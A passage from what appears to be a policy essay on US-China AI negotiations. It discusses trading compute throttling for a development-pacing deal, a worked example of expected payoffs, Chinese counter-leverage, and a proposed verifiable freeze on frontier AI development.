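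Some agreements are worth having whichever country leads in AI. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. The AI incident channel and the reported understanding on military decisions have a similar purpose.

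In August 2026 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, called for talks to distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress thought the two governments should start with a narrow definition of such threats and expand it later. But one ability can fall into both categories. A model that finds flaws in software endangers everyone if criminals have it, and it gives an advantage to a government that has it alone.

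Beijing may also care less about these dangers than about its position. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that China worries most about falling further behind, and second about misuse by non-state actors. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which the columnist mentioned the nuclear cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a Chinese participant replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

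### Trading throttling for pacing

In October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed a way to get a larger deal. They argue in the legal publication Lawfare that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Washington would give up throttling if Beijing agreed to pace development, hence the article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing". The obvious target is China's access to chips and rented compute.

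Their premise fits the worked example. China expects 0.4 from racing, after costs, but a deal based on today's division would give it 0.35. A slower pace would also take away China's chance to catch up.

The threat is meant to worsen what China would get without a deal. Beijing could still believe that China would close the gap under present conditions, but it would expect worse conditions if it refused the deal. Since Washington wants at least 0.7, Beijing would have to accept 0.3 or less. Throttling would therefore have to cut the share China expects from racing from 0.5 to 0.4 or less, leaving at most 0.3 after costs.

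This calculation assumes that Washington's forecast stays at 0.8. If throttling raised the American forecast by as much as it lowered the Chinese one, the two would still add up to 1.3 and there would still be no deal. The threat works best if Washington already expects strict controls and Beijing doubts they will happen, which seems plausible.

Even if the threat worked, China would get only 0.3. That may be enough if Beijing refuses second place because it expects to do better by racing. If it finds second place itself intolerable, Washington would also have to offer China a way to catch up, which contingent terms could provide.

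China can make threats too. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes how Beijing's restrictions on rare earths have turned export controls into a contest where both sides have leverage. Rhodium Group thinks fear of retaliation could keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. Throttling would also become less effective as China made more of its own chips. If Beijing expects the American compute advantage to fall to 5 to 1 by 2030 even under strict controls, it may decide to wait.

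Washington already carried out part of the threat when it restricted overseas compute in November. To use that rule in a bargain, Washington would have to offer to lift it, and Beijing would have to believe the next president would not restore it. Rendall and colleagues think both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, but warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. An open threat to hold China back could have that effect.

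*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments make a mostly one-sided deal in which China monitors American companies and may receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. China's threat makes the absence of a deal worse for the United States, but it could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

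### Freezing the frontier

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using today's safe AI systems. A freeze is unattractive under either forecast. If Washington expected its lead to grow, it would be giving up that growth. Beijing could see the agreement as keeping China permanently in second place, since Chinese companies could not train new models to match the best existing American ones.

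Suppose a freeze would preserve today's division of 0.65 to 0.35 and remove all danger of catastrophe. Washington would prefer the freeze if it thought racing had more than about a 6% chance of destroying the prize. Beijing's threshold would be 10%, because it expects to gain proportionally more by racing. Many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues, and at that level Beijing would be almost indifferent between freezing and racing. If both governments instead expected to lose ground by racing, a freeze would appeal to both even without any fear of catastrophe.

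American opponents of a pause often give China's likely refusal as their reason. The Center for American Progress quotes Bessent as saying in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his calculation. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei, who had rejected a full pause a month earlier, said in December that he would support one if it included a verifiable global freeze with China. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to meet that condition. They also describe how to introduce the agreement in stages, so that each government could test the other's compliance before giving up much.

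A strong fear of catastrophe would make governments more willing to sign but could make the freeze harder to enforce. When Gan assumes that a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than start racing again. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the cheater. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Scher and colleagues rely less on a threat to resume racing than on monitoring chips from the factory onwards, so that a cheater would have little compute to use in secret.
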